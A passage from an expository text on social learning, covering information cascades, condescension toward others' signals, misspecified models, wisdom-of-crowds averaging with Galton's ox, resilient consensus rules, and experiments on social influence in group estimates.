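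Comparing the states directly with one another can go wrong when some have more labelled trials than others. In one of the 2019 examples, an agent had 45 trials for the true state and between 100 and 1,250 for a false one. The labelled results all matched their states' frequencies exactly, but the direct comparison favoured the false state. This can happen because a false state with frequencies close to the true ones can fit the evidence better if it has many more labelled trials.

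Members of a network combine these ratios by geometric averaging, and every member's value converges to the equally weighted geometric average of the individual ratios. Hare, Uribe and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Gaussian Uncertain Models*, prove the same for real-valued measurements. As the number of labelled trials grows without limit, the network accepts only the true state, provided that the members' signals can jointly rule out the others. With few trials, it may accept several states or none. But the method needs past trials in which somebody knew the true state, and the two communities have no record of hospital cases from vaccines already known to work or to fail.

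## People who decide one after another and underrate those before them

In the networks so far, people passed on their beliefs, which shift a little with every new signal. But people often see only what others do. A farmer may know which of two seeds her neighbours planted without knowing how sure they were, so she learns little about the evidence behind their choices. If each person also chooses only once, a population of calibrated people can settle on the wrong choice. People who underrate one another's information can avoid this, as long as they don't underrate it too much.

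### How a herd forms

Suppose farmers decide one after another whether to switch to the new seed. Each has grown it for one season and received one signal, which is right 80% of the time. They all read their signals accurately, see every earlier choice, and toss a coin if the evidence is balanced. The new seed is better.

Ada goes first. She has had an unlucky season, so she keeps the old seed. Ben can infer from her choice that her signal was low. If his own signal is low, he keeps the old seed too. If it is high, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin. Suppose he also keeps the old seed.

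Cara goes third and has a high signal. Ada's choice divides the odds on "better" by 4. Ben's choice is weaker evidence because he may have tossed a coin. He would keep the old seed 60% of the time if the new one were better and 90% of the time if it were not, so his choice multiplies the odds by 2/3. The odds are now 1 to 6, and Cara's high signal raises them only to 4 to 6. She keeps the old seed, as she would with a low signal, so Dan, who is next, learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same odds of 1 to 6 and also keeps the old seed. So does everyone after him, although 80% of them have high signals.

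The farmers have formed a *herd*, a run of people who all choose the same action, each partly because the others did. Economists say an *information cascade* has begun when people stop acting on their own signals. Abhijit Banerjee and, independently, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch introduced the idea in 1992. Bikhchandani and colleagues' formula gives the herd an 86% chance of being right with these signals, compared with 80% for a farmer who decides alone, and the chance stays at 86% however many people join. With signals that are right 55% of the time, the herd is right only 57% of the time. If the farmers could see one another's signals, those late in the line would almost never go wrong.

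Everyone in the herd reasons well. Cara makes the best choice for herself, but Dan can't infer her signal from it. A wider range of options usually helps. If farmers could switch any number of acres, and a near miss paid almost as well as the ideal number, each farmer's acreage would reveal their signal. Banerjee's model is an exception because people choose a point on a line and only the exact right point pays. A newcomer does better by copying someone else's point than by choosing one close to it, so people can herd on a wrong point.

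### Signals of unlimited strength

A strong enough signal would lead someone to break a herd that is choosing wrongly. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen proved in 2000 that accurate, rational people are certain to settle on the right choice eventually if there is no limit to how strong signals can be, but may settle on the wrong one forever if there is.

Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate the difference with signals between 0 and 1. In one example, a signal s has density ½ + s if the seed is better and 3/2 − s if it is not, so no signal changes the odds more than threefold. Once earlier choices have pushed the odds past 3 to 1 in either direction, everybody ignores their own signal, so later choices carry no information and the odds stop changing.

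In the other example the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s, so a signal near 0 or 1 can change the odds by any factor. Suppose the belief people form from earlier choices settled short of certainty. Each newcomer would then have a fixed chance of a signal strong enough to overrule it, and this chance would be larger if the herd were wrong. An observer counting the dissenters would eventually become certain, so the belief cannot settle short of certainty.

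A single dissenter is enough to tip the public belief to their side, because everyone knows that only a strong signal could have led someone to dissent.

But eventual success may take a very long time. Dinah Rosenberg and Nicolas Vieille (2019) call learning *efficient* if the expected number of wrong choices is finite. When signals can be arbitrarily strong, the number of wrong choices is always finite, but the expected number can be infinite if very long delays are not rare enough. Whether that happens depends on how often very strong signals arrive.

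### What happens when everyone underrates the others

In *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024) study what happens when people read their own signals correctly but misjudge how often others get very strong ones.

A *tail exponent* measures how common strong signals are. Let q be a person's belief in one option, based only on their own signal and even starting odds, and let F(q) be the probability of a belief that low or lower. The tail exponent is the number α for which F(q) shrinks like q^α as q approaches zero. In the example with densities 2s and 2 − 2s, the private belief equals s, so F(q) = q and the exponent is 1. If the exponent is 2, halving q makes a belief that low or lower four times rarer. In Arieli and colleagues' example with beta distributions, the probability of a signal that leaves someone less than 1% sure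 of an option is 1% if the exponent is 1, 0.03% if it is 2 and 0.001% if it is 3. For accurate people, learning is efficient only if the exponent is below 1, which requires strong signals to be quite common.

People are *condescending* if they believe that the exponent for others is higher than it is. In the model, everyone makes the same mistake and knows that the others make it too. They misjudge other people's signals, whereas Liu and colleagues' conservative agents misjudge their own.

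In their main theorem, Arieli and colleagues prove that if the believed exponent differs from the true one, the expected number of wrong choices is finite exactly when the believed exponent is larger by less than 1. Outside that range, people may never settle on the right choice.

To see why, suppose that the first n people have all made the same choice. Each new person who joins the run makes the others a little surer of it, because someone might have dissented if the run were wrong. People who think that strong signals are rare would not have expected a dissenter anyway, so they gain less confidence from each choice. With a believed exponent α̃, their doubt about the run shrinks roughly like

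n^(−1/α̃)

The next person dissents only if their own signal makes them less sure of the popular choice than this doubt. If the run is wrong, such a signal points towards the truth, and its chance is about the doubt raised to the power α. If the run is right, such a signal is misleading and rarer still, with a chance of about the doubt raised to the power α + 1. So the chance that the next person breaks the run shrinks like

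n^(−α/α̃) if the run is wrong, and n^(−(α+1)/α̃) if it is right

If the chance that the nth person breaks a run shrinks like 1/n or more slowly, somebody is certain to break it eventually. If the chance shrinks faster, for example like n^(−1.2), the chances add up to a finite total, so the run may last forever. Good learning requires wrong runs to end and right runs to have some chance of lasting. Wrong runs always end if α̃ is at least α, and right runs can last if α̃ is below α + 1.

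### An example with a true exponent of 2

The table applies this to beta-distributed beliefs with a true exponent of 2. It gives approximate values after 1,000 people have all made the same choice.

| Believed exponent | Doubt about the run | Chance that the next person breaks it if it is wrong | Chance if it is right | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 6 million | a wrong herd can last forever |
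| 2 (accurate) | 0.9% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 300,000 | people settle on the truth, but expected mistakes are infinite |
| 2.5 | 1.8% | 1 in 550 | 1 in 47,000 | people settle on the truth, and expected mistakes are finite |
| 3.2 | 3.1% | 1 in 180 | 1 in 8,600 | no herd lasts forever |

People who believe the exponent is 1.5 overrate one another. They take 1,000 identical choices as very strong evidence, and the chance that the next person breaks a wrong run of n choices falls like n^(−1.33). A wrong run that has reached 1,000 choices has about an 81% chance of never ending, even though some people will receive arbitrarily strong signals.

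People who rate their predecessors accurately are the borderline case. After n wrong choices in a row, the chance that the next person dissents is about 1/(2n), so someone always breaks the run eventually. But about half of the wrong runs that reach 1,000 people go on to reach 4,000, about half of those reach 16,000, and so on, which makes the average length infinite.

With a believed exponent of 2.5, half of the wrong runs that reach 1,000 choices end within another 450. A right run of that length has about a 90% chance of lasting forever. If someone breaks it, the wrong run that follows is short on average, and another right run soon begins.

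At 3.2, people discount the others so much that runs of right choices must end too, because the chance of dissent falls only as n^(−0.94). But the harm comes very slowly, since a run of 1,000 right choices has an even chance of lasting more than 200,000 further choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues remark that no data could distinguish signals of unlimited strength from signals whose strength has a very high limit. The theorem's upper boundary, like the infinite average for accurate people, describes an endless line and is a weaker guide to a line of a few thousand people.

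Condescension makes a person less likely to be right. An accurate newcomer among condescending people would know that the group's choices contain better evidence than its members think, and so would dissent less often and be right more often. The extra dissent from condescending people helps those later in the line, who learn from it. Since everyone in the model is condescending, each person is right less often because of their own condescension but benefits from the condescension of those before them.

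Mild condescension also leaves a margin for error, much as caution did in the 2019 model. People who believe that the exponent is 2.5 learn efficiently if the true figure is between 1.5 and 2.5, whereas someone who judges others accurately has no margin for overrating them. But the useful error is now in the opposite direction, because mistaken members of Liu and colleagues' networks needed to listen more, while people in a herd need to listen a little less.

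### A few people who ignore the herd

A group may need only some of its members to underrate the others. Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, divide a population into rational people and a minority of overconfident "entrepreneurs". The entrepreneurs trust their own signals too much, so their choices reveal information that would stay hidden in a herd. They also make more mistakes and die more often. Bernardo and Welch use this trade-off to explain how overconfidence can survive. The best share of entrepreneurs for the group depends on its size and on how overconfident they are.

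Bikhchandani and colleagues work through a case in which only Ben is overconfident, very slightly, and everybody else knows it. If his signal conflicts with Ada's choice, he follows the signal instead of tossing a coin, so Cara can infer both signals. If each signal is right 80% of the time, this raises the later herd's accuracy from 86% to 91%. Ben is right 80% of the time either way, because the evidence is balanced when his signal and Ada's choice conflict.

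Slight overconfidence does not always prevent wrong herds, however. Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017) note in *How fragile are information cascades?* that in Bernardo and Welch's model, a wrong herd can last if the entrepreneurs give earlier choices any weight, so the group is certain to learn the truth only if they ignore those choices entirely. Arieli and colleagues' mildly condescending people learn the truth without ignoring others entirely because some of them receive arbitrarily strong signals, which is impossible when signals take only two values.

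Peres and colleagues analyze the extreme case exactly. Each person has some chance of being a *revealer*, who ignores earlier choices and follows their own signal, and nobody knows who the revealers are. If signals are right 80% of the time, a revealer has an 80% chance of dissenting from a wrong herd but only a 20% chance from a right one. Later people can therefore judge whether a herd is right by how often people dissent from it.

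If a fixed share of people were revealers, mistakes would never stop. With one revealer in ten, at least 2% of choices would be wrong however long the line became. If the share falls too fast, only finitely many revealers ever appear, and a wrong herd may never be corrected. Peres and colleagues prove that the best policy makes the person in position t a revealer with probability proportional to 1/t.

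If signals are right 80% of the time, their formula gives the person in position t a probability of about 10/t of following their own signal. Roughly the first ten people do so, then one in ten around the hundredth position and one in a hundred around the thousandth. In total, about 55 of the first thousand people follow their own signals, and only about 125 of the first million. The chance of a wrong choice falls roughly as 2/t, reaching about 0.2% at the thousandth position, while an ordinary herd is wrong 14% of the time.

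### What a planner can do with accurate people

The benefits of condescension raise the question of whether better rules could lead accurate people to the same result. Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, study a planner who sees all earlier choices, decides what to tell each newcomer about them, and can offer money for choosing a particular option. Private signals have a tail exponent, as in Arieli and colleagues' model, and people are accurate and rational.

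Hiding information can help a little. Suppose signals are right two thirds of the time, apart from rare conclusive ones. If everyone sees everything, they all follow the first person until a conclusive signal contradicts the herd, so the herd starts out wrong a third of the time. If the planner hides the first choice from the second person, the third person sees two independent choices, and the herd then starts out wrong about 26% of the time.

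But if the exponent is 1 or more, no policy of this kind makes the expected number of mistakes finite. The better people are informed about earlier choices, the more likely they are to choose well, but the more they ignore their own signals, so later people learn less from them. Rosenberg and Vieille had left open whether some disclosure policy could avoid this trade-off. Brandl and colleagues prove that none can for signals of this type.

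Brandl and colleagues prove that payments can make learning efficient only if the planner keeps offering subsidies almost as large as the whole value of choosing correctly, to infinitely many people. The useful subsidy goes to people who choose against the herd. When somebody follows the herd despite the subsidy, the herd looks more trustworthy, so the next subsidy has to be larger. The planner rarely has to pay, because few people take the unpopular option, and the expected payments can be as small as the planner likes.

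A planner who could set how strong a signal must be before someone dissents could prescribe the thresholds that mildly condescending people use. This would require neither money nor secrecy. People who judge their predecessors accurately would not choose these thresholds, because the benefit goes to others. Condescending people adopt them because they think it is in their own interest.

### When small errors about others are disastrous

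Mild condescension helps people learn, but some other misjudgments of people ruin learning even when they are tiny. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, study a large population in which each person starts with one private signal, for example about the quality of a product. People then repeatedly meet others at random and see what they chose. Choices depend on taste as well as belief. If people know how tastes vary in the population, they all learn the true quality.

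Now suppose people slightly overrate others' enthusiasm. They think 51% of people would buy a product of middling quality, when only 50% would, and they make a similar error at every other level of quality. If everyone believed the quality was middling, they would see 50% buying instead of the 51% they expected, and conclude that the quality was a little lower. Fewer people would then buy, and the share would again be about a percentage point lower than expected. People's estimates would keep falling until they reached the lowest possible quality. The real quality would not prevent this, because after the initial signals it affects choices only through people's beliefs.

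Frick and colleagues call this *decoupling*. They prove that for any state, an arbitrarily small error about tastes can make everyone certain of that state, whatever the truth is. Small errors do far less harm to a lone learner who keeps receiving new signals.

The number of possible states also matters. If quality had only a few possible levels, a gap of one percentage point would be too small to push people from one level to the next. Frick and colleagues find that, for any finite list of states, people still learn the truth if their error is small enough, but the largest error they can tolerate shrinks to zero as the list becomes finer. They suggest that a central bank or consumer agency may sometimes do better by releasing vague information.

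In *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, Bohren and Hauser (2021) study people who choose one after another, each with a new private signal. These people may misjudge the signals, other people's preferences or the way others reason, and different people may make different errors. Bohren and Hauser conclude that if everyone's model is close enough to correct, everyone learns the truth with probability 1.

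The crucial assumption is that actions are *uniformly informative*, meaning that for each of the two states, some action is always more likely in that state than in the other, however sure people have become. A permanent minority who follow their own signals would guarantee this. Their choices continue to depend on the real state, so small errors cannot accumulate as they do in Frick and colleagues' population.

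The people in Arieli and colleagues' model do not satisfy this assumption, because the chance of dissent shrinks towards zero as a run grows. Any degree of overrating others therefore leaves some chance of a permanent wrong herd. That chance is negligible when the error is very small. With a true exponent of 2 and a believed one of 1.99, it is far below one in a trillion, according to the calculation behind the table. But in Frick and colleagues' model, an equally small error can make failure certain.

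Bohren and Hauser also find that the effect of a bias can depend on where people get their information. In their model, people who overreact to signals learn the truth if they see signals directly, but their beliefs may swing back and forth forever if they learn from one another's actions. Similarly, radical agents learn when alone but hover short of certainty in a large network that averages arithmetically. An unbiased person who doesn't realise that others are biased can go as far wrong as they do.

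### People who choose again and again

Each person in a herd receives one signal and acts once. People might do better if they received new signals and could revise their choices. In *Rational Groupthink*, Harel, Mossel and colleagues (2014) study a group whose members each receive a new private signal every period, choose an action, and then see what everyone else chose. All members are rational, read their signals correctly, and try to make the best choice for the current period.

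Everyone in the group eventually learns the truth, as each would alone, but watching one another speeds this up surprisingly little. Harel and colleagues measure speed by how fast the chance of a wrong choice shrinks, and they prove that this speed has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the size of the group. If signals follow a normal distribution, any number of people who watch one another's actions eventually do worse than four people who share their signals. Their general formula gives almost the same result for signals that are right 80% of the time, with a ceiling of about 3.7 times the speed of one person alone.

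The cause is a wrong consensus in the early periods. Each member needs strong private evidence to go against everybody else. When nobody dissents, the members take this as further support for the consensus, although all of them may have evidence against it that is too weak to act on. Harel and colleagues show that if a wrong consensus lasts long enough, every member's own signals will almost certainly point to the right action, yet nobody takes it. They call this *rational groupthink*.

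The effect begins early in large groups. In another version of the model, Harel and colleagues divide a fixed amount of information among the members of a group. As the group grows, it becomes almost certain that everyone will follow the first period's majority for any given number of periods. That majority is right about 79% of the time, whereas members who shared their signals would be right 99.9% of the time by the tenth period.

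A 2026 result by Brandl, cited by Brandl and colleagues, limits how much condescension could help here, even though people who underrated the others would dissent sooner. Even if a planner dictates how every member responds to signals and actions, there is a limit on how fast the slowest learner can learn, and it does not rise with the size of the group.

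## Crowds that average one estimate each, with and without the extremes

A herd wastes most of its members' signals. If people instead write down their estimates before hearing anyone else's, one signal each can be enough, because some guess too high, others guess too low, and their errors tend to cancel in the average. In this classical wisdom-of-crowds argument, as in the 2019 model, a group can do better than its members. But the argument relies on a large number of people instead of a continuing flow of signals, and caution can make the average worse.

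### Galton's ox

In 1906, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the entry cards, discarded 13 defective ones and ranked the other 787 estimates. Galton (1907) reported in *Vox Populi* that the *median*, or middle estimate, was 1,207 lb, and that the dressed ox weighed 1,198 lb.

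Both figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found that the median was 1,208 lb and the true weight 1,197 lb. The mean was also 1,197 lb, which only one of the 787 competitors guessed.

Galton preferred the median because a majority of competitors would reject any other figure as too high or too low. In *Statistical Investigations*, his biographer Karl Pearson quotes his complaint that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". But the median was less accurate than the mean here. The low estimates were further from the middle than the high ones, so the mean fell below the median. Wallis points out that dropping equal numbers of the highest and lowest estimates moves the average from 1,197 lb towards the median of 1,208 lb, which increases the error.

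One ox is weak evidence for either method. The estimates had a standard deviation of about 62 lb. Even if they were independent and centred on the truth, the mean of 787 of them would typically miss by 62 ÷ √787, or about 2 lb, so an exact match took a little luck.

### What the error identity guarantees

An exact identity connects the crowd's error to the errors of its members. Write gᵢ for person i's estimate, ḡ for the average of all n estimates and G for the truth. Then

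(ḡ − G)² = (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢ − G)² − (1/n) Σᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates. Each person's error is (gᵢ − ḡ) + (ḡ − G), where gᵢ is that person's estimate, ḡ is the crowd's average and G is the true value. Squaring this and averaging over everybody gives the result. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero. The estimates need not be independent, as *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out.

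Suppose five people estimate how many hours a barn repair will take, and they answer 90, 95, 100, 105 and 400. The mean is 158 and the median is 100. Perhaps the repair takes 100 hours and the fifth person is unreliable. Or perhaps it takes 400 hours, because the fifth person looked under the floor and found rot while the others judged the barn from outside.

| | Repair takes 100 hours | Repair takes 400 hours |
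|---|---|---|
| Average individual squared error | 18,030 | 73,230 |
| Spread of the estimates | 14,666 | 14,666 |
| Squared error of the mean | 3,364 | 58,564 |
| Squared error of the median | 0 | 90,000 |

The identity guarantees that the mean's squared error is no larger than the members' average squared error, but the mean can still be farther from the truth than most members. If the repair takes 100 hours, for example, four of the five people are closer than the mean.

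Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, found that about 85% of a group of 39 economists forecasting American output beat the group's average, because four of them were so far off. Across 8,650 sets of economic forecasts, the average beat every forecaster in only 1.7% of cases and beat most of them in 66.8%. When Reia and Fontanari replaced the economists with simulated forecasters who had the same spread but no bias, the figures rose to 16.3% and 99.8%, so much of the real forecasters' error must have been shared.

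Reia and Fontanari conclude that the crowd's reputation comes from selective attention, since people remember the successes. But nobody knows in advance which forecaster will do best. Picking one at random gives an expected squared error equal to the average individual squared error, and the identity ensures that the squared error of the mean is no larger.

More disagreement does not necessarily make a crowd more accurate, even though the spread has a minus sign in the identity, because the spread cannot change while everything else stays fixed. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) points out that a group's average individual error must be at least as high as its spread. In the barn example the spread is 14,666 whichever answer is right, but the mean's squared error is 17 times as large if the repair takes 400 hours as it is if the repair takes 100. If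 it takes 100 hours, removing the crank cuts the spread from 14,666 to 31 and the mean's squared error from 3,364 to 6. Reia and Fontanari also found that forecasts with a wider spread tended to have a larger crowd error.

### When the middle estimate is right

Dietrich and List (2026) give conditions in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* under which the probability that the median is right approaches 1 as the group grows. The conditions are that people judge independently, that everyone's judgments have the same distribution, and that each person is more likely than not to avoid overestimating, and likewise for underestimating.

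Suppose each person has a 40% chance of guessing too low, a 15% chance of being right and a 45% chance of guessing too high. In a large group, the median estimate will be right. If the chances are instead 30%, 15% and 55%, the median will be too high however many people take part, but the estimate 40% of the way up the ranking from lowest to highest will be right. Choosing that estimate requires knowing the size of the bias. In Galton's competition, the true weight ranked 353rd among the 787 estimates, about 45% of the way up.

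The median also resists deliberate exaggeration. Suppose the fifth barn estimator believes the answer is 110 hours. If the group averages its estimates, this person can bring the result to 110 by reporting 160. If the group uses the median instead, any report above 100 gives the same result, so exaggerating gains nothing.

This protection reduces precision even when nobody is biased or dishonest. Pearson notes in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* that the median has a larger probable error than the mean. If errors follow a normal distribution, the median needs about 57% more people to be as precise as the mean. No formula can determine from the five barn estimates alone whether the 400 comes from a crank or from the only person who looked under the floor.

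### Errors that people share

Averaging cancels only errors that differ from person to person. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ and each has variance σ², the average of n estimates has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

With a correlation of 0.2, ten people are about as accurate as 3.6 independent ones, and a million people are no better than five independent ones. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites work showing that social influence can strengthen such correlations.

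Caution can lead people to share an error. Suppose that oxen at the show usually weighed 1,100 lb, and that every competitor had moved their estimate a fifth of the way towards that figure. The average individual squared error would have fallen from about 3,830 to 2,830. But the mean estimate would have fallen to about 1,178 lb, and its squared error would have risen from 0 to about 380. Each person's caution reduces their own random error, which averaging would have removed anyway, and adds a bias that averaging cannot remove.

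In Liu and colleagues' model, by contrast, caution creates no lasting bias. The agents keep receiving signals, which eventually make up for it.

### One estimate each, followed by conversation

People often discuss their estimates, and the discussion changes how much each one counts. In Golub and Jackson's model of one-off estimates and repeated averaging, the group ends up at the average of the starting estimates, weighted by influence. If the starting estimates are independent and each has variance σ², and person i's influence is sᵢ, the final estimate has variance

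σ² × Σᵢ sᵢ²

If ten people have equal influence, their squared shares of influence sum to 10 × 0.1² = 0.1, so the variance of their average is a tenth of one person's. If one of them holds 40% of the influence and the other nine share the rest equally, the sum is 0.4² + 9 × 0.067² = 0.2. The variance doubles, and the ten people are only as accurate as five with equal influence. Adding more people helps little if the influential member keeps 40%, because that share alone contributes 0.16. Even with a million other members, the network would be no more accurate than about six people with equal influence.

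This explains why Golub and Jackson require the largest influence to shrink to zero. Since the influences add up to 1, the sum of their squares is at least the square of the largest and at most the largest itself. The variance therefore goes to zero if and only if the largest influence does.

A small group can keep a lasting share of the influence even if nobody in it seems dominant. Suppose everybody gives at least 10% of their attention to the same five commentators, however large the society becomes. The five together then hold at least 1/11 of the influence, and a society of millions can be no more accurate than 605 independent people. That is accurate enough for most purposes, although the society fails the condition. Golub and Jackson also show that how quickly a society agrees does not indicate how accurate it is. A society that immediately adopts its leader's opinion agrees as fast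 as one that immediately averages everyone's.

Golub and Jackson's condition assumes that everybody starts with an estimate. If some people start without one, each informed person's estimate gets a weight that depends on how many people are closest to that person in the network. According to *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016), a network that meets the condition may then use only a fraction of the available signals. Hostility can do more damage. In *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025), some people move away from the opinions of others, and if the network splits into two equal hostile camps, the average final opinion is zero whatever the truth is.

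Conversation can also reduce the members' average error without reducing the group's error. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) derives from the error identity that the change in average individual error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in spread. If the five barn estimators have equal influence, they all settle on 158 hours. When the truth is 100, the average individual squared error falls from 18,030 to 3,364, but the group's error stays the same. Only the crank becomes more accurate, while the other four, who were at most 10 hours out, are now 58 hours out.

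### Dropping the neighbours' extremes

The damage is worse if the crank refuses to move. Under repeated averaging, a single member who never changes their estimate draws everybody else to it, so the other four would end up at 400. Engineers face this problem with networks of sensors or robots, some of which may be broken or under an attacker's control. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analyse a rule that discounts extremes in the most literal way. Each member chooses a number F, the most faulty neighbours it wants to withstand, and repeats three steps:

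1. Collect the neighbours' current values and sort them.
2. Drop the F highest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than F. Do the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. Take a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

The next table shows one round of the rule for the barn example, with F = 1 and equal weights. Everyone hears everyone else, and the fifth person stays at 400.

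| Own estimate | Neighbours' estimates dropped | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 400 | 97.5 |
| 95 | 90 and 400 | 100 |
| 100 | 90 and 400 | 100 |
| 105 | 90 and 400 | 100 |

In later rounds the four settle on 100. But if the repair really takes 400 hours, the rule prevents them from ever learning that, whereas plain averaging would have brought them all to the correct figure.

LeBlanc and colleagues prove that the values of the normal members never leave the range in which they started, because a faulty neighbour's value can survive the trimming only if some normal member's value is at least as extreme. This guarantees a reasonable answer if the normal members start close to the truth, but it does not make them more accurate.

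Whether they also come to agree depends on the network. For example, suppose eight people are in two groups of four. Each person hears everyone in their own group and two people in the other, and uses F = 2. If one group starts at 90 and the other at 110, everyone drops both outside values, so the groups never agree, even though nobody is faulty.

The exact condition for agreement assumes at most F faulty members in the whole network, each of whom may send any value but must send the same one to all neighbours. For any two groups with no members in common, either every member of at least one group must have at least F + 1 neighbours outside it, or at least F + 1 people across the two groups must have that many neighbours outside their own group. A member drops at most F values on each side of its own, so if F + 1 outside neighbours all disagree with it in the same direction, at least one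 of their values gets through. Requiring F + 1 such people ensures that at least one is not faulty.

If every member hears every other member, the condition holds whenever fewer than half of the members are faulty. Sparser networks tolerate fewer faulty members. In *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022) checked the theorem with a computer proof assistant and corrected an imprecision in its statement.

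Trimming could also help a network that keeps receiving signals. In a large group of radical 90/10 agents with a self-reliance of 0.1, a small shared doubt grows by about 9% per round under plain averaging. If everyone ignored the highest and lowest quarters of their neighbours' beliefs, they would exclude the large doubts of members who had just seen a misleading signal, and the shared doubt would shrink by about 9% per round.

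But trimming can discard the estimates of the only people who have any information. Suppose 10% of a large group receive useful signals, the other 90% receive noise, and everybody starts at 50%. With plain averaging, they all eventually learn the truth, by the theorem about accurate readers. If everyone ignores the top and bottom quarters, the uninformed majority fills the middle of every list, and its belief stays at 50% forever.

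### When part of the network is missing

A network can also lose members whose choices helped others learn. *On social networks that support learning* (Arieli, Sandomirskiy and Smorodinsky, 2021) studies people who arrive in random order, receive one signal each, and make one choice after seeing what their friends chose. A network supports *robust learning* if almost all participants would still choose correctly when only a sizeable fraction of the members took part, whichever members those were.

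Some networks learn well but fail this test. Suppose 10,000 ordinary people each watch the same 99 celebrities, and the celebrities watch them. On average, about 100 ordinary people choose before the first celebrity does, each following their own signal. The first celebrity sees these independent choices and is almost certain to choose correctly, and people who choose later learn from the celebrity's choice. But if the 99 celebrities take no interest in the question, the ordinary people have nobody to watch. Each is then only as accurate as their own signal, even though the celebrities make up less than 1% of the network.

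Arieli, Sandomirskiy and Smorodinsky show that certain *expander* networks, which are well connected although each person has relatively few friends, support robust learning. No member is more prominent than the others, and learning survives even if an opponent removes most of them. However, robust learning does not guarantee protection against people who misread their evidence, because removed members send no information, whereas the negative agents in the 2019 model keep sending wrong information.

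### Many people or many signals

In the classical argument, averaging does not remove the bias of a minority. Suppose ninety of a hundred people make unbiased estimates of a quantity whose true value is 100, and the other ten tend to be 40 too high. Their average will tend to be near 104, and the average of a larger crowd with the same proportions will tend to be even closer to 104. But in the 2019 simulation, ninety conservative agents bring ten negative ones all the way to the truth if self-reliance is not too high.

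A continuing flow of signals is part of the reason, and another is that the agents in the 2019 model choose from a short list of states. If a hundred people repeatedly weighed an object whose true weight was 100, and ten of them had scales that read 40 too high, a network that combined beliefs geometrically would settle on 104 if any weight were possible. If the only possible weights were 100 and 200, the same people would become certain of 100, because they could not settle on a weight in between.

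A simple vote has the same advantage. Suppose each of the hundred agents in the 2019 simulation sees one signal and votes for the state it favours. The ninety conservative agents are each right 80% of the time and the ten negative ones 20% of the time, so about 74 agents vote for the true state. The chance that the true state fails to win a majority is below one in a million. A large enough vote needs only slightly more than half of its members to be conservative, while Liu and colleagues' network needs two thirds. The vote also takes one round, whereas the network can need more than a hundred. Dietrich and List state the general principle that members of a large group need to be competent only on average, as long as they judge independently.

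But a vote needs somebody to count it, and it fails if everyone's signal is wrong for the same reason. If a drought makes the better seed lose on most farms in one season, most farmers will vote for the worse seed, however many take part. Farmers who keep planting both seeds and sharing their beliefs can recover, because the next season's weather will be different. But more seasons cannot correct a misreading that everybody shares, such as Ben's belief that a better seed almost never loses.

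## Experiments with groups of people

Designers choose the signal model and self-reliance of simulated agents, but real people already have their own. Cautious members can help a real group only if it contains some and the others respond to them roughly as the models assume. Psychologists and economists have run many experiments in which people see one another's estimates or choices. Most gave each participant only one look at the evidence, so they resemble Galton's competition followed by a conversation more than they resemble the 2019 model.

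### Estimates that draw closer together

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is. The students worked in 12 groups of 12, in separate cubicles. They answered each question five times in a row and earned money for each estimate within 40% of the truth. For two questions, students saw only their own earlier answers. For another two, they also saw the group's average after each round, and for the remaining two, they saw everyone's estimates.

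Many students chose the wrong order of magnitude, which badly skewed the first estimates. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the students' estimates had an arithmetic mean of 2,644 and a geometric mean of 132. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean as the group's estimate. When students saw one another's estimates, the spread shrank sharply but the group's error did not fall significantly. Neither changed much when students answered alone. Seeing the others' estimates also made students more confident in their answers.

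However, the error identity implies that the members themselves became more accurate. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* reanalyses 2,236 group answers from this experiment and five others. The spread of estimates shrank in 90% of those answers. People who changed their estimates were usually more likely to improve than to get worse, even when the group's average got worse. So the network in Zurich helped its members but not an outsider who wanted the group's opinion. The outsider also got a narrower range of opinions, with the truth further from its middle.

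Lorenz and colleagues noticed another kind of caution. Students' first estimates varied less when they knew that others would see the results. The researchers suggest that students may have given more "conservative" estimates to avoid standing out. This caution is about other people's opinions rather than the evidence, and it could do the same harm as competitors all shifting their guesses towards the usual weight of an ox.

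### Accurate people who revise less

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that the group's average can improve too. They recruited 1,360 people online and put them in groups of 40 to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the number of candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. In 13 decentralised groups, everyone had four neighbours. In another 13, one central person was connected to everyone else, and the others were connected only to that person. In eight control groups, participants had no contact with each other. Everyone gave three estimates of each quantity, and those in networks saw their neighbours' average before the second and third.

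The table shows the results in standard deviations of the first estimates.

| | Decentralised, first estimate | Decentralised, third estimate | Control, first estimate | Control, third estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within the group | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Average individual error | 0.99 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Error of the group's mean | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

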